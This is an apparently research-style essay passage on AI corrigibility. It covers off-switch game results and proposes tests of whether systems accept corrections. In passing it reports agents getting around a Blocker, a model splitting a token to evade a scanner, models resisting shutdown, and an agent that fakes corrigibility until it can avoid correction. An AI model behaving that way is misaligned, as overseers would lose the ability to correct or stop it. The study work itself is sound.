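The robot in the game is uncertain about what the person wants, but the game assumes that it considers the right range of possibilities. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what happens if a programming error breaks that assumption.

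In his example, a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, and a safe one is worth 1. In 10% of robots, a sign error turns the −50 into +54. A robot with the error prefers the risky action whichever case it believes it is in, so an order to shut down gives it no information that would change its choice. Robots with the error therefore cause a loss of 50 in 5% of all games. This is an average loss of 2.5 per game, more than the 2 that the person can gain at best.

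Programming the robot to obey the shutdown order without deciding for itself raises the average to 0.9. This works only if the robot can't avoid the situation in which the order takes effect. If it can, the faulty robot avoids that situation. Carey also tries rewarding the robot for shutting down, but a large reward makes the correctly programmed robots shut down too. Compensating the robot for what it would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the button leaves it slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding the button leaves it slightly better off.

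People need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong, which may include the system's model of what they want. If the system's reason to obey depends on that model, it may no longer have that reason when the model is wrong. To guard against this, the system would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which Carey considers computationally intractable.

Milli and colleagues (2017) take a more favourable view of disobedience. They prove that a robot does no worse on average when it departs from a person's orders, provided that its beliefs about the person's wishes are correct. To detect incorrect beliefs, they suggest that the robot follow orders at first and check whether its model predicts them. Carey replies that the robot would still be incorrigible for any kind of error this check misses. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls it a matter of debate whether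 this freedom to disobey is a feature or a bug.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original model's bell curve and pattern of human error typically unrealistic, and works out the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of error. This makes the result more general, but it doesn't answer Carey's criticism, because a robot can still hold the wrong belief.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another weakness in their game, which is that the robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. If it could learn this elsewhere, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. Christiano also doubts this approach, because a small error in how the robot infers a person's values could make the two adversaries. He would rather the system turn off simply because its overseer wants it to.

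### What the experiments rewarded

None of the meta-learning experiments put a correction in conflict with the reward. Co-Reyes and colleagues trained their agent to imitate experts that were completing the task the corrections described, and Klissarov and colleagues rewarded their student for reaching the right answer after a hint. Both systems did well in training by following corrections. A system that aims to be correctable would score well on such a test, but so would one that follows corrections only when they help it earn reward.

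The results therefore don't favor either Christiano or Soares and colleagues. In any case, the simulated agent couldn't have disabled anything or misled anyone, and Soares and colleagues expect problems with corrigibility only in agents with enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider doing so.

A conflict did arise in Saunders and colleagues' *Road Runner* experiment, where the agent found a way around the Blocker to score more points. The agent had no concept of an overseer and wasn't defending its goal. The result is much like what Soares and colleagues predict for penalties, but the agent learned the behavior through ordinary trial and error alone. The OpenAI model that split an authentication token to get past a scanner was more capable, but it too was pursuing a task rather than protecting itself from modification.

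Researchers have also directly tested whether language models accept being stopped or changed. Some models resisted in some tests, depending on the set-up and instructions.

Training can also teach a learner to avoid interruptions if they reduce its reward. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Orseau and Armstrong showed in 2016 that certain learning methods can still find the policy that would earn the most reward without interruptions, provided that interruptions aren't too frequent. These methods remove one way training could teach a system to resist interruption, but they don't give it a reason to keep its off switch working.

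Concluding that people can control a system because it accepts corrections requires inferring that corrections will also work on new tasks, that they will fix errors people can't see, that the changes will last, and that corrections will still work on systems with reasons to resist. Evidence for one of these inferences provides little support for the others.

### New tasks

The best evidence for transfer to new tasks is that Liang and colleagues found a gain with unfamiliar types of robot. Klissarov and colleagues also found a gain outside mathematics, though this is less clear evidence of transfer.

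A stronger test would change the tasks, the people giving corrections and the kind of correction together. It would compare the trained model with a model whose first attempts are equally good, so that any later difference would come from the use of corrections. Some corrections should require the model to abandon a task or undo its own work, because an overseer may need both and a model that has learned to revise an answer after a hint has not practised either.

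### Errors that people can't see

Suppose a system has 100 faults, its overseers can see 80 of them, and the system repairs 90% of the visible faults in each round of correction. After two rounds, about 21 faults remain, 20 of which were hidden from the overseers. Further rounds hardly help unless someone, or the system itself, finds the hidden faults.

The off-switch game shows how a system can accept correction without being under control. A person who approves everything never stops a good action, so the robot loses nothing by waiting for approval and has no reason to disable the switch. But the switch gives no protection, because the person never stops a bad action either.

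Charlie Steiner considered a related problem in a 2018 post, *Can few-shot learning teach AI right from wrong?*, which he quoted at length in *How to get value learning and reference wrong* (2019). He imagined an AI that learns to predict the world, then receives some labelled examples of good behaviour, and then tries to bring about whatever it classifies as good. He objected that what people mean by "good" is a small target, and that many other concepts fit the examples about equally well. *CoinRun* is a simple case of this ambiguity, because reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level both fit the training examples.

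More examples might not help, because people make mistakes when they choose them. The concept that best explains a set of examples is "the things people would give as examples", which includes the mistakes. If realistic plastic strawberries can fool people, a system that learns this concept may count plastic ones as strawberries. Steiner hoped to avoid this by having the system treat examples as a person's attempt to point at something. But the system would first have to identify the person who is pointing, which raises the same problem. He later concluded that he had been wrong to treat interpreting this pointing as a skill separate from understanding people.

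Steiner expected the gap between the examples and what people mean to become a problem only once an AI is very smart and outside its training conditions. Researchers could look for smaller versions of the problem earlier by planting faults in a system's work, letting the overseers see only some of them, and keeping a separate record of the rest. If correcting the visible faults also reduced the hidden ones, the system would probably have learned something about what the overseers wanted. If the hidden faults stayed or increased, it might have learned only what the overseers notice. The researchers could also count how often the system reported a fault that nobody had asked about.

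### Changes that last

Shi and colleagues' robot kept many of its corrections after retraining, while Welte and colleagues found that a lasting correction could damage behaviour that had worked before. Each study's results cover later attempts by the same robot. To show that control lasts, researchers would need to repeat the tests after training the system on something else, and again after replacing it with a new version.

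Soares and colleagues' example of the building site suggests another test. Many software agents can delegate work to other agents, so a correction has to reach those agents too. Researchers could correct an agent, then give it a job it must delegate, with the task set up so that passing on the correction takes slightly longer than omitting it. An agent that obeys the correction itself but omits it from its instructions to others would fail, as the agent with the heavy machinery did. The same test could use an order to stop instead of a correction to the work.

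### Systems with reasons to resist

To test this inference, researchers would have to give the system something to lose by accepting a correction, and a way to avoid the correction. For example, an agent could earn points for finishing a job and then receive an order to stop halfway, with access to the file that carries out the order. The researchers would vary the number of points at stake and include runs in which the agent loses none by stopping. If the agent stopped equally often however many points it would lose, that would be evidence that it doesn't accept corrections only because they benefit it. If it stopped less often as the loss grew, its behaviour in ordinary tests would be a poor guide to how it responds when it has more to lose.

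The test also has to establish that the agent can work out how to resist by changing the file, since passing would otherwise mean little. Researchers would have to repeat the test as systems improve. If Christiano's argument is right, more capable systems will be at least as good at recognising that their overseers want them to stop, so a decline in acceptance of corrections as capability rises would count against the argument.

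A system that accepts corrections in many tests could still resist them later. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that pursues the goal its programmers intended only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction. In every test before that point, it would accept corrections just as a corrigible agent does. To tell the two apart, researchers would need evidence about how the system chooses its actions as well as a record of what it did.
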